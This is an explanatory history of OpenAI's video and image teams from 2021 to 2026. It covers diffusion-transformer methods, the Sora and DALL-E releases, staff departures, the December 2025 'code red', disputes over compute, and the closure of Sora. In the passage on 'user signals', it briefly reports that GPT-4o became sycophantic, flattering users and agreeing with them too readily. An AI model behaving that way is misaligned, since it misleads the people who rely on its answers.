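# OpenAI's Sora and DALL-E teams after the company put ChatGPT first in 2026

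## Sora, DALL-E and the people who built them, up to late 2025

Sora and DALL-E are OpenAI's families of AI models for making video and images, respectively, from written descriptions. On 3 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that their teams "felt neglected and under-resourced" because the company considered their projects less relevant to ChatGPT. The Irish Times also ran the full story, as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Seven weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), OpenAI said it would close Sora. In May it withdrew the last DALL-E models but continued to release new image models inside ChatGPT. How far the teams' complaint explains these decisions depends partly on what they made, who was on them, and who had already left when the story appeared.

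### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the models in this history are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to clean them up. In training, a program takes a real photograph and mixes in random noise, a little at first and then more, until only static remains. A neural network receives one of these spoiled versions, along with a number for how spoiled it is, and has to estimate the noise. As Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, write it, the picture at step t is

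x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t is a fixed number that falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t goes up. Training adjusts the network until the squared difference between its estimate and the true ε is as small as possible.

To make a new picture, the program runs this process backwards. It starts from pure static, has the network estimate the noise, removes some of it, and repeats. Peebles and Xie used 250 rounds per picture when they scored their models. A label or text prompt steers the result because the network receives it together with the noisy picture. To strengthen the prompt's effect, the program can run the network once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerate the difference between the two estimates.

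William Peebles, who later ran Sora, did this work as an intern at Meta's AI laboratory while he was at the University of California, Berkeley. Earlier diffusion models used a U-Net, a network that passes filters over neighbouring parts of an image. Peebles and Saining Xie replaced it with a transformer, the design behind large language models, which are trained mainly on text to predict the next piece of a sequence. A transformer works on a list of items called tokens, and uses a mechanism called attention to update each token with information from the others.

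A picture therefore has to be turned into a list. Peebles and Xie first used an existing compression network to shrink a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels to a grid of 32 by 32 positions, with four numbers at each. They then cut the grid into square patches and treated each patch as one token. Reducing the patches from four positions wide to two raised the number of tokens from 64 to 256. In their largest model, this increased the computation for a single pass from 29.1 billion arithmetic operations to 118.6 billion but barely changed the number of values the model had to learn.

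Across the twelve combinations of model size and patch size they trained, more computation went with better pictures. The model that used the most computation beat all earlier diffusion models on a standard test, scoring 2.27 on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real photographs (lower is better). The design has since spread widely, and *Generative Models*, a survey from August 2026, counts diffusion transformers as a dominant family. The result also matters for the later quarrel over resources, because if quality rises with compute (the processing capacity of AI chips), a team working this way always has a reason to ask for more.

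### From pictures to video

Sora applied the same method to video. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes the steps but omits the model's size and implementation details. One network compresses a clip in time and space, and the program then cuts the compressed clip into "spacetime patches". In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Peebles compared such a patch to a little cuboid covering a small area of the frame over a short stretch of time. Sora learned to predict clean patches from noisy ones and a text prompt. This is much the same task as estimating the noise, since subtracting the noise leaves the clean patches.

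To make a clip, Sora arranges random patches in a grid of the desired length and shape, then cleans up the whole grid at once. A wide grid gives a widescreen video, and a tall one gives a video for a phone. A grid one frame deep gives a still picture, so Sora was also an image model. OpenAI showed it making stills of up to 2048 by 2048 pixels.

A language model, by contrast, writes one token at a time, choosing each from the text so far. Peebles argued in the interview that this approach had worked badly for video because quality drifted or decayed as a clip went on. A diffusion transformer produces the whole clip at once, and every patch can draw on every other. He said this was why Sora could keep track of an object that disappears behind something else. It is also part of why video takes so much computation.

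OpenAI's researchers wanted Sora to do more than make short films. They argued in the 2024 report that a model which predicts video well enough must learn how physical scenes behave, and that larger versions might become general simulators of the physical world. As evidence, they published mostly sample clips, such as a painter leaving strokes that stay on the canvas and a bitten burger that keeps its bite marks. They also listed failures, such as glass that does not shatter properly. These clips make the idea plausible, but they can't show how often the model gets the physics right. The goal still gave the Sora group its own research agenda, with no direct connection to a chatbot.

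### The products, 2021 to September 2025

The first DALL-E, described in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), generated images much as a language model generates text, rather than by diffusion. One network compressed each picture into 1,024 tokens, each with one of 8,192 possible values. A transformer then read up to 256 tokens of caption and predicted the picture's tokens one after another. Token-by-token methods can be slow. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, gives 30 seconds on one chip as an example of how long a single image can take.

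DALL-E 2 followed in 2022 and switched to diffusion. *A Comprehensive Survey of Foundation Models in Medicine* (2024) describes its two stages. The system first turned the prompt into a compact numerical summary of the intended image, and a diffusion model then made the image from that summary.

DALL-E 3 came out in September 2023. James Betker wrote in a blog post, *DALL-E 3* (2023), that it had been a labour of love for him, Aditya Ramesh and Gabriel Goh for a little over a year. The main advance was in the training data. Image models often ignored parts of a prompt, and in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues suspected that noisy and often wrong captions in the training data were the cause. They trained a separate model to write detailed captions, relabelled the training pictures with them, and found that the image model followed prompts much better.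 The Sora team then used the same method to recaption all of its training videos.

OpenAI previewed Sora on 15 February 2024 with clips of up to a minute, but did not put it on sale until 9 December, when it released a faster model called Sora Turbo. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), Sora Turbo made clips of up to 20 seconds, and subscribers to the cheaper of two ChatGPT plans could make up to 50 low-resolution videos a month. OpenAI admitted that the model often got physics wrong and that the company was still trying to make the technology affordable.

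On 25 March 2025, between the two Sora releases that matter most here, OpenAI replaced DALL-E as ChatGPT's default image generator with a new one built into its GPT-4o model. It kept DALL-E as a separate option for users who, in the words of OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), "hold a special place in their hearts" for it. The new generator was the first in the GPT Image line.

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, together with a social video app for the iPhone, also called Sora. The new model generated speech and sound effects as well as video. It also showed failure more realistically. In earlier models, a basketball that missed the hoop might jump into it anyway, because the prompt had asked for a basket. *Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025) says that in the new model the ball rebounds off the backboard. The team said Sora 2 might be "the GPT‑3.5 moment for video", referring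 to the language model that ChatGPT first ran on. The app let people record their face and voice once and then put themselves, or consenting friends, into generated clips. It was free at first and open by invitation in the United States and Canada.

### Who worked on video, and who on images

Jin and Toonkel (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, reported that Sora was part of a world simulation team under Aditya Ramesh, the first author of the 2021 DALL-E paper. The team worked apart from the core research group, which built the language models for ChatGPT, and kept its work closely guarded from the rest of the company. Some former employees described it as a startup within a startup.

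OpenAI's credits for Sora 2 list Peebles as the head of Sora and Ramesh in the leadership under "Organization". They also list 26 people under research and 47 under product, so by September 2025 the team was substantial and had its own engineers and designers. Two of its leaders had come from elsewhere in the company. Rohan Sahai, who ran the product side, had started on ChatGPT. Thomas Dimson, an engineering lead who had once worked on Instagram's ranking system, joined OpenAI when it bought his startup.

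The image team is harder to identify, because the credits for the March 2025 image generator don't mention a DALL-E team. They list Gabriel Goh as the lead for "Image Generation" and Prafulla Dhariwal as the lead of a "Multimodal Organization", the part of the company that worked on models handling images or sound as well as text. Nine months later the arrangement looked much the same. OpenAI's *全新 ChatGPT 圖像功能登場* (2025), the Chinese-language announcement of the image model it released on 16 December, lists Goh as research lead and Dhariwal as multimodal lead. It also lists Peebles ("Sora Lead") and Ramesh ("World Simulation Lead") among the project's leaders.

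OpenAI had people whose main job was image generation, but by 2025 they were building GPT Image, and some of them also worked on Sora. Four of the 14 people in the "core team" for the December 2025 image model also had credits on Sora 2. The overlap went back to at least the 2024 Sora report, which has 13 authors. Four of them, Tim Brooks, Li Jing, Yufei Guo and Ramesh, had also worked on the DALL-E 3 paper. Dimson said in the Sequoia interview that the Sora app was partly inspired by watching colleagues play with the unreleased image generator, passing a picture around and altering it in turn.

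In its February 2026 story, the newspaper referred to "teams working on video and image generation models Sora and DALL-E", which does not quite assert that a DALL-E team existed. OpenAI had replaced DALL-E as ChatGPT's default ten months earlier, so the newspaper most likely meant Goh's image generation group, or part of it, and used a name that readers would recognise. The story doesn't settle the point, but the newspaper did not report that a dedicated team was still developing DALL-E in early 2026 and was badly short of chips.

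Credits are also imperfect evidence, because they record who contributed to a release, not who reports to whom or who still works at the company. For instance, the December 2025 list includes thanks to Ji Lin, whom Meta had announced as a new hire that summer.

### Departures and offers before 2026

Tim Brooks was the first important loss. He and Peebles had become close friends as doctoral students at Berkeley and joined OpenAI in early 2023. Jin and Toonkel describe Sora as Brooks and Peebles's joint idea, and Brooks's name comes first on the 2024 report. In October 2024, two months before the public could use Sora, he announced that he was going to Google DeepMind to work on video generation and world simulators (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind hires key OpenAI Sora researcher for 'world simulator' project*). By January 2025 he was recruiting for a new team there, which would work with the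 groups behind Google's Gemini, Veo and Genie models (SiliconANGLE, *Google’s DeepMind is recruiting AI researchers to advance world model development*, 2025). He publicly thanked OpenAI for an "amazing two years" and gave no sign of a grievance, but people rarely do in such posts, so this is weak evidence either way. His move to a rival to do the same research at least suggests that he had not lost interest in it.

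Most of the rest of the original group stayed. The 2024 report has 13 authors, ten of whom appear on the research or product lists for Sora 2. An eleventh, Li Jing, is thanked. Only Brooks and Clarence Ng are missing, though Ng may still have been at OpenAI.

The larger threat came from Meta. In the spring of 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began recruiting for a new laboratory, approaching dozens of OpenAI's leading researchers in person and offering very large pay packages. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported four of the hires on 28 June: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. A few days later Fortune (2025) published Zuckerberg's memo to staff, which introduced 11 recruits, seven of whom had worked at OpenAI. Most had built language or reasoning models. Yu had led OpenAI's perception team, and Bi had led the later stages of training for its multimodal models, which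 is closer to image generation but still a different job.

Two of the seven had worked directly on image generation. The memo introduced Huiwen Chang as a co-creator of GPT-4o's image generator and the inventor of two earlier image systems at Google. Ji Lin had helped build the same generator and several other OpenAI models. Both are listed as research contributors in the March 2025 credits, outside the "foundational" and "core" groups. The DALL-E 3 paper marks four researchers as its main authors (Betker, Goh, Li Jing and Ramesh). All four were still in the credits for the December 2025 image model, Goh as research lead and the others in research roles.

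The image group lost at least two people to a competitor before 2026. The memo gives no reasons for their departures, so it is unclear whether they left because they felt neglected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked of Meta offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. With that much money available, people would leave well-supported teams too, and several did.

Peebles was also on Meta's list. Jin and Toonkel, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that he received an offer and briefly considered it, and that OpenAI kept him by giving him a raise. His responsibilities then grew, and he oversaw the training of a new video model and the creation of the consumer app. Sahai recalled that work on the app began around 4 July 2025. The app launched less than three months later.

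None of this suggests that OpenAI was depriving its video team of resources in the summer of 2025. Jin and Toonkel report that OpenAI's researchers could see on an internal dashboard how the company divided its chips between groups, and that some were surprised by how much went to Sora, given that video tools earned little and did nothing to improve the language models. The two reporters do not say how large the share was or exactly when their sources saw it, so it can't be compared directly with the complaint of February 2026. The team might have had plenty of chips in September and too few by January. It might also have had more than its colleagues thought fair but less than it needed, since video models can use a great deal of computing power.

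## The December 2025 "code red" and the February 2026 report of neglected teams

OpenAI's priorities changed sharply on Monday 1 December 2025, between the launch of the Sora app and the Financial Times story, when Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". He told them to work on improving ChatGPT and let other projects wait. OpenAI had declared code reds before. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company used the label when it wanted a "focusing effort on one particular topic".

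### What Altman asked for

The immediate cause was Google, which two weeks earlier had released Gemini 3, a model that beat OpenAI's best on several tests. Google's chatbot was also catching up in popularity. Google put Gemini's monthly users at 650 million in October, up from 450 million in July. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so the real gap was wider than the difference between the two figures. Anthropic had also released a new model in November that was better at automating coding and office work. Three years earlier, Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025).

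The code red nearly reversed advice Altman had recently given staff. eWeek's *OpenAI Braces for Turbulence as Google Surges* describes an earlier memo in which he told them to keep to "very ambitious bets" even if OpenAI fell "temporarily behind in the current regime".

Most public information about the December memo comes from the Wall Street Journal and The Information, whose accounts other outlets largely repeated. Newser's *Altman* (2025), summarising the Journal, reports that Altman delayed projects in advertising, health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. He wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and more personal, according to the Associated Press (2025). Search Engine Journal adds that he wanted it to answer a wider range of questions.

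As part of the order, Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams and planned a daily call for those responsible for the improvements. Managers asked some employees who worked on advertising, shopping and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to spend more time on ChatGPT. These details come from NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push, Reveals Internal Memo*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. They are good evidence that OpenAI reassigned staff that winter, but they don't mention anyone from Sora or the image group.

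Altman also called for "better use of user signals". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) explains this as training on data such as users' one-click feedback instead of relying on professional evaluations. An earlier move in this direction had made people use ChatGPT noticeably more, but it had also helped make the GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In the same memo, Altman wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard that scores models by asking users to pick the better of two answers (Tangermann, *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*).

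The three Journal reporters saw the memo as Altman taking sides in an old argument inside OpenAI over whether to focus on winning over ordinary consumers or doing great research. That may oversimplify the dispute, since Chen and others would say the company can do both. But if managers judge projects by whether ChatGPT's users notice an improvement, research on simulating the physical world will rank low, however good it is.

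### Where images and video stood in the memo

The memo seems to have treated image generation and video very differently, which fits poorly with a later story that grouped the two teams together.

According to the Bloomberg story that NDTV ran, The Information reported that Altman wanted to focus on model behaviour and image generation. This is a second-hand account of a leaked memo, and most other summaries leave images out, but it is still quite believable. Google had released an image model, Nano Banana, in August, and Gemini gained users afterwards. A stronger version, Nano Banana Pro, spread widely online after 20 November because it could put clean text into pictures and edit an image without starting again. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI releases new image model*, presented OpenAI's new model, released on 16 December, as part of the staff's response to the code red.

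Several employees told The Information that advances in the underlying model's intelligence no longer seemed to matter to most ChatGPT users. In earlier years, every big upgrade had brought a surge in use. Image generation was also an obvious place to look for the next surge, because almost anyone can see when a picture is better.

If Altman did list image generation among his priorities, OpenAI is unlikely to have regarded the image group's work as irrelevant to ChatGPT in December. The group's complaint could still be genuine. It might date from earlier in 2025, since Altman would have had less reason to declare image generation a priority if it had been one all along. Or it might be about research, since a company can push hard to ship an image feature while refusing chips for work on new ways of making images.

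The release date doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations. The new model came out only 15 days after the memo, so OpenAI probably did most of the work before the code red. That suggests the image group had a reasonable amount of computing power in the autumn, though perhaps less than it wanted.

The first reports of the memo didn't mention Sora, but about a week later Schechner and colleagues wrote that Altman wanted OpenAI to pause "side projects like its Sora video generator" for eight weeks. It isn't clear from this wording whether Altman named Sora himself or the reporters chose it as an example. It's also unclear what the pause involved. The Sora app stayed open, so OpenAI was still using chips to make clips for users, and the pause presumably applied to development of the model and the product.

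This is the strongest dated evidence that OpenAI lowered the video team's priority, but it is also evidence that the measure was temporary. An eight-week period starting on 1 December would have ended on 26 January, eight days before the Financial Times story appeared. Other delays from the memo turned out to be short. For example, OpenAI announced in January that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT (Sen, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Focus Triggers Senior Staff Exodus*). Given the newspaper's account, people on the Sora team might have been describing either a pause that was just ending or a longer decline that the pause made obvious.

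### What the Financial Times reported

Cristina Criddle wrote the story, which The Irish Times and Ars Technica reprinted, the latter as *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026). Its main claim is that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the large language models behind ChatGPT, and that senior people had left as a result. The newspaper cited 10 people for this general shift only, though coverage of the story often mentions them as its sources. It attributed its more specific claims to other sources, which it described more vaguely.

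| Claim | Source given |
|---|---|
| OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to language models | 10 current and former employees |
| Researchers outside language models often had requests for computing power refused, or got too little | "Multiple people close to the company" |
| The Sora and DALL-E teams felt neglected and under-resourced | "People familiar with the matter" |
| OpenAI wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the past year | One person |
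| OpenAI reorganised teams around ChatGPT | "Others" |

Some of these people may well be among the 10, but the newspaper doesn't say so. "People familiar with the matter" could be current or former members of the Sora team, or managers elsewhere who had heard them complain.

The second claim depends on how OpenAI allocates its chips. A researcher with an idea has to apply to top executives for computing "credits" and for access to the technology the project needs. Chen described the process from the executives' side in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview published on the day of the code red memo. Every one to two months, he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, went through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects and ranked them. The ranking guided how they allocated compute, partly so that the 500 or so people in research would know the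 priorities. He said the hardest decisions were about projects "that we just can't fund right now", and that people were very creative in trying to get chips through backroom deals.

In both descriptions, executives ranked projects and some got nothing. The newspaper's sources added that, over "recent months", the people who lost out were often those who did not work on language models.

They also complained of grants that were too small to validate the research, which can do nearly as much harm as a refusal. An AI method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers usually have to train several models of increasing size to show that it scales. Peebles and Xie trained 12 such models to make their case for the diffusion transformer. With enough credits for only two or three small ones, they might not have been able to make it. A researcher without that evidence also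 has a weak application at the next ranking, so one low ranking can lead to another.

The story mentions Sora and DALL-E in only one sentence, directly after the passage on credits. It reports that the teams "felt neglected and under-resourced" because their projects "were deemed less relevant to ChatGPT", but does not identify who made that judgment. The newspaper did not separately establish that the teams lacked resources, and no one in the story describes a particular request from either team that executives turned down.

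It is reasonable to infer that the Sora team was among the researchers whose requests failed, since a diffusion model for video is not a language model. The inference is weaker for the image team, because the generator that had replaced DALL-E was part of a language model, GPT-4o. Whether the image developers counted as people who "did not work on large language models" depends on what the sources meant by that phrase.

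The story contains no figures for either team's compute, whether in chips, money or share of the total. It also doesn't include either team's size before or after the shift, or the names of anyone who had left. OpenAI had the numbers on its internal dashboard, but without figures for at least two dates, readers can't tell whether the teams had lost resources or had gained them more slowly than others.

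The sentence may still be true. Reporters often can't publish details that would identify a source, and several people described the same mood in two teams. This is reasonable evidence of low morale, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had cut anything.

### The three people who left

The newspaper named three people who had left "over the strategic shift". None of them worked on video or images, and only one is known to have left over computing power.

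Jerry Tworek, the vice-president of research who led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to work on continuous learning, in which models keep learning from new data without losing what they already know. People close to him said the leadership rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, leading to a stand-off with Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising.

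Tworek's case is the strongest evidence in the story for its general claim, because it includes a name, a date and a specific request. It also complicates the idea that OpenAI favoured language-model researchers over everyone else, since Tworek had led one of the company's most important language-model programmes and still couldn't get what he wanted for a different line of work. OpenAI may have favoured a few main bets over all other research, and neglected video and continuous learning because neither was one of them.

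Andrea Vallone led research on model policy, which included how ChatGPT should respond to people in mental distress. She joined Anthropic in January. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to the chatbot. That complaint is about ChatGPT, not about chips going to the wrong projects.

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in 2025 and suggested that it was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. TechBriefly dates his departure to September, before Gemini 3 and the code red. If that is right, he can't have been reacting to either.

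The newspaper didn't mention the people who had already left the image and video groups for Google DeepMind and Meta. They left too early to have been reacting to that winter's events.

Several people in the story were sympathetic to the company. One former employee called the competition "a crazy, cut-throat race" and said it often requires a company to focus on what it already knows how to do. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argued that having the best model was no longer the point, because the habits of OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users would protect it better than a research lead. On that view, the unhappiness of a video team is acceptable. The argument is serious, but it offers little comfort to people who joined OpenAI to do research. It also assumes that users won't leave for a better chatbot, and the code red suggests that Altman was less sure of this than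 Xiao.

### Whether Chen's reply contradicts the story

Chen rejected the newspaper's account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up "the majority of our compute and investment", and that OpenAI had hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves, on questions beyond any single product. The two accounts can both be true, although they appear to conflict.

Chen had made a similar but more specific claim on Core Memory two months earlier, saying that more compute went into exploration than into training "the actual artifact", meaning the finished model. An estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, supports this. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments,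 basic research, generating training data and other development work. These figures are rough because Epoch based them on press reports of OpenAI's total spending and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. But the gap is so wide that Chen's claim would hold for 2024 even if the figures were well off.

His reply to the newspaper was a bigger claim, because "our compute" covers everything OpenAI runs, including the chips that run ChatGPT for its users. An estimate for 2024 doesn't establish the share in early 2026, because the company had added many users and launched a free video app over the previous year.

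The bigger difficulty is that Chen's statement doesn't address the complaint from the newspaper's sources about the treatment of work outside language models. His example of long-term research on the podcast was reasoning, an unpopular bet when OpenAI began it more than two years earlier and by then a standard part of language models. In his reply to the newspaper, he pointed to the company's long-term plan for an "automated researcher". Both are long-term goals, but OpenAI pursued at least the first through language models. His remarks quoted in the newspaper don't mention Sora or DALL-E.

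Some arithmetic shows how much room this leaves. If research gets a share r of all compute, and language models get a share m of the research, then everything else in research gets

r × (1 − m)

Suppose that research gets 60% of the total (r) and language models get 95% of research's share (m). Research then has a clear majority, as Chen said, while video, robotics and every other subject outside language models share 3% of the total. These percentages are invented, but they are consistent with Chen's reply.

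"Under-resourced" is also ambiguous. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Three per cent of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, or three times the estimated cost of all the final training runs for the models released from the 2024 budget. A team could get more chips every year while its share shrank, and still have too few to keep up with Google. Its members would feel neglected even though an executive could honestly say that the company had never spent more on their work.

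The two accounts differ on the "hundreds" of exploratory projects. If many of those had too little compute to test anything, as the newspaper's sources suggest, then the number of projects is a poor measure of the health of research at OpenAI. Chen gave no figures for the projects' size.

Chen was also speaking publicly for the company while it competed for staff and investors. On the podcast he said that OpenAI could match Gemini 3 "easily" on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) quotes Altman telling TIME in August 2026 that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be "specifically on pretraining". Chen may have believed what he said, and he could have been comparing models that OpenAI had not yet released. But Altman's admission makes it easier to understand why executives, who were trying to repair the company's main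 product, would have turned down other requests that winter.

### How the story changed as others repeated it

Within days, other outlets published short versions of the Financial Times story, and several overstated its claims about Sora and DALL-E.

The most misleading change is to a quotation. A former senior employee told the newspaper that OpenAI had been willing in theory to do other kinds of research, but had made it so hard to direct resources to them that "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets". In the original, this comes four paragraphs after the sentence on Sora and DALL-E. The American Bazaar put it immediately after its own sentence about the two teams and dropped the word "former", so readers would think a current senior member of one of those teams had said it. The speaker may have worked on one of them, but the newspaper doesn't connect the speaker with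 any team.

The same article attributes the claim about refused requests to all 10 employees, while the newspaper had attributed it to an unspecified number of people. It also says that OpenAI had redirected "computing power and staff" to ChatGPT. The newspaper's word was "resources", and it mentioned staff only in connection with Tworek's requests and a general reorganisation. The difference matters because losing colleagues to another team is more serious than being refused chips, and the newspaper did not report that Sora or the image group had lost staff this way.

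Other versions reported the shortage without saying that it was a feeling. Sen, writing for the financial news site Benzinga in an article partly produced with AI tools, described the teams as "reportedly under-resourced". TechBriefly wrote, without "reportedly", that the teams "are under-resourced". Sen also left out Chen's claim about the majority of compute, the only part of Chen's reply that someone could in principle check.

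TechBriefly then misquoted Chen, though it preserved his meaning. He had told the newspaper that combining research with products "strengthens our science by accelerating feedback, learning loops and rigour". Sen paraphrased this, and TechBriefly put quotation marks around a nearly identical line, so that Chen appears to have said that the practice "strengthens the company's science by speeding up feedback, learning cycles, and rigor".

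The only departures Benzinga's article names are those of Tworek, Vallone and Cunningham. Readers would naturally take its headline, "OpenAI's ChatGPT Focus Triggers Senior Staff Exodus-Sora, DALL-E Teams Hit", to mean that many people had left Sora and DALL-E, and the headline contributed a good deal to the idea that the two teams had lost staff.

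## How OpenAI closed Sora, March to September 2026

OpenAI kept improving Sora in the seven weeks between the Financial Times story and the announcement that it would close the product. It released new features for developers and app users, and was testing a version for film studios. Anyone following these releases would have had little reason to expect the closure. Even at Disney, which had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, many executives had less than an hour's warning.

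### New features in March

The biggest update came on 12 March, in the API, which developers use to call OpenAI's models from their own software. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists clips of up to 20 seconds, extensions of existing clips, and reusable characters. Developers could also submit video jobs in bulk. The higher-end model, Sora 2 Pro, could now make video in 1080p, standard high definition, for $0.70 a second, or $14 for a 20-second clip.

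Some of this was catching up, since the first public version of Sora had already made 20-second clips in December 2024. But OpenAI also seemed to be planning ahead. On the same day, it introduced a new way to edit existing videos through the API and told developers it would deprecate the old one, called "remix", in six months. Moving developers to a new tool would have made little sense if the company had already decided to switch off the whole API that September. The new tool lasted only 12 days past the date set for deprecating remix.

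On 13 March OpenAI removed Sora 1, the older version, for users in the United States. This seemed like an upgrade at the time, though in hindsight it looks like the first stage of the closure. PiunikaWeb (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that OpenAI wanted to stop maintaining both versions and move everyone to Sora 2. That explanation is believable because OpenAI kept working on Sora 2 and, according to TechInformed, added an editor to Sora on the iPhone and the web on 19 March.

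The trial with film studios was less public. Jin and Toonkel report that OpenAI had recently begun piloting an enterprise version of Sora for companies such as Disney. Selected Disney executives would have been able to use it for work ranging from marketing campaigns to special effects, without giving OpenAI access to that work. Studios guard unreleased films, so they would probably have insisted on this privacy before buying. Disney expected to introduce the tool as early as the spring. When Altman went to an Oscars party in Los Angeles that month, OpenAI was weeks away from being able to license Sora's tools to Hollywood.

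All this is good evidence that people at OpenAI were still developing Sora after the code red's eight-week pause should have ended. It is weaker evidence that executives supported the project, because features released in March have usually been in preparation for some time, and a team normally keeps working until someone tells it to stop.

The pause may have applied mainly to larger projects. On 13 January, during the pause, OpenAI switched developers who used the standard Sora 2 model to a newer version labelled 8 December 2025, a week after Altman's memo. Engineers had probably done most of the work on that version before the code red, but OpenAI didn't hold back the release.

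### The cancelled model and the decision to close Sora

One of those larger projects was a new video model meant to power video generation inside ChatGPT. Jin and Toonkel report that Sora's researchers were about to begin the training run, the computation that builds a model from data, when OpenAI calculated what it would cost and cancelled it. The reporters explain that video models are far more expensive to create than language models because they have to process whole moving scenes, not just text. Their report doesn't give the estimated cost or the date of the cancellation.

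The cancelled run is the first publicly known case of OpenAI refusing the Sora team computing power for a particular project. It therefore supports the Financial Times' sources, but how strongly depends on when it happened. In Jin and Toonkel's account, executives began to look harder at Sora after its usage flattened at the end of 2025, and they cancelled the run at some point after that. A cancellation in January could be what the newspaper's sources were upset about, but one in March would have come after their complaint, which must then have had other causes.

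The newspaper had linked the teams' neglect to their projects' lower relevance to ChatGPT. But the cancelled video model was meant for ChatGPT, so a direct connection to the company's main product was not enough to protect an expensive project. Executives may have doubted that video would do much for ChatGPT's users, or they may have stopped treating ChatGPT's popularity with consumers as the main test for projects.

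Managers' remarks to staff that month point towards the second explanation. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told a company-wide meeting that "we cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests". She added that OpenAI had to "nail productivity", particularly for businesses. Gizmodo took both quotations from the Wall Street Journal, which had obtained details of the meeting. In *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*, Arámburo (2026) adds that Simo said Altman, Chen and other leaders were working out which areas to deprioritise. They expected to tell staff in the following weeks.

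The Journal's report appeared on Monday 16 March, but Peers, in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*, places Simo's remarks in the week before. If Peers is right, Simo warned staff about side quests in the same week that OpenAI expanded the Sora API and removed Sora 1. The people releasing the new features quite possibly didn't yet know that Sora was at risk. The quoted remarks don't mention Sora, and OpenAI released the video editor after the meeting.

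The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools* describes the new focus as a direct response to Anthropic's success with business customers, who were buying its coding tool Claude Code and its office assistant Cowork. In December Altman had been worried mostly about Google and consumers' use of ChatGPT, but by March the priority was coding and business software. This change weakened Sora's position, because a video feature might have attracted consumers to ChatGPT but would do little for a company that wanted help with its software.

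Jin and Toonkel write that after this review, OpenAI first planned to continue selling video features through ChatGPT, and only later decided to cut Sora altogether. Under the first plan, the company could have closed the social app and kept the technology in ChatGPT, as it had already done with image generation.

It is unclear whether OpenAI cancelled the new model's training run because it no longer wanted video in ChatGPT, or lost interest in video there once it had no new model to offer. The cancellation didn't force the company to close Sora, because OpenAI could have put the existing Sora 2 model into ChatGPT. It would still have needed enough chips to make clips for ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

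### The announcement of 24 March

OpenAI told employees about the closure at a meeting on Tuesday 24 March. The Journal broke the news, according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. The Sora team posted a short farewell on X that began, "We're saying goodbye to the Sora app." The team thanked users, acknowledged that the news was disappointing, and promised to share timelines "for the app and API" and details on how users could preserve their work.

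At first it was unclear how much of Sora OpenAI was closing. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) said that the company had mentioned only the end of the standalone app on social media, while the Journal was reporting the end of Sora as a whole. The post also mentioned a timeline for the API, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the company had decided "to discontinue Sora in the consumer app and API". TheWrap's *RIP Sora* quoted the post as a goodbye to "Sora", without the word "app", which made it sound broader than the version in PetaPixel and AP (2026).

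Neither the post nor the statement to CBS News mentioned video inside ChatGPT. The Journal reported that OpenAI was ending all its video projects, including the plan to let people make videos in ChatGPT. Disney understood it the same way, saying in a statement that day that it respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business". Nothing OpenAI has released since contradicts either account.

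OpenAI attributed the decision to the demand for compute. It told CBS News that it was making trade-offs every day "in how we apply compute across research, product launches and inference" (running a finished model to answer users' requests). The company also said that Sora's researchers would continue to work on world simulation, now for robotics, and that ChatGPT would keep its image generator. Altman wrote to staff that he was encouraged by their willingness to make "difficult trade-offs" for the good of the company.

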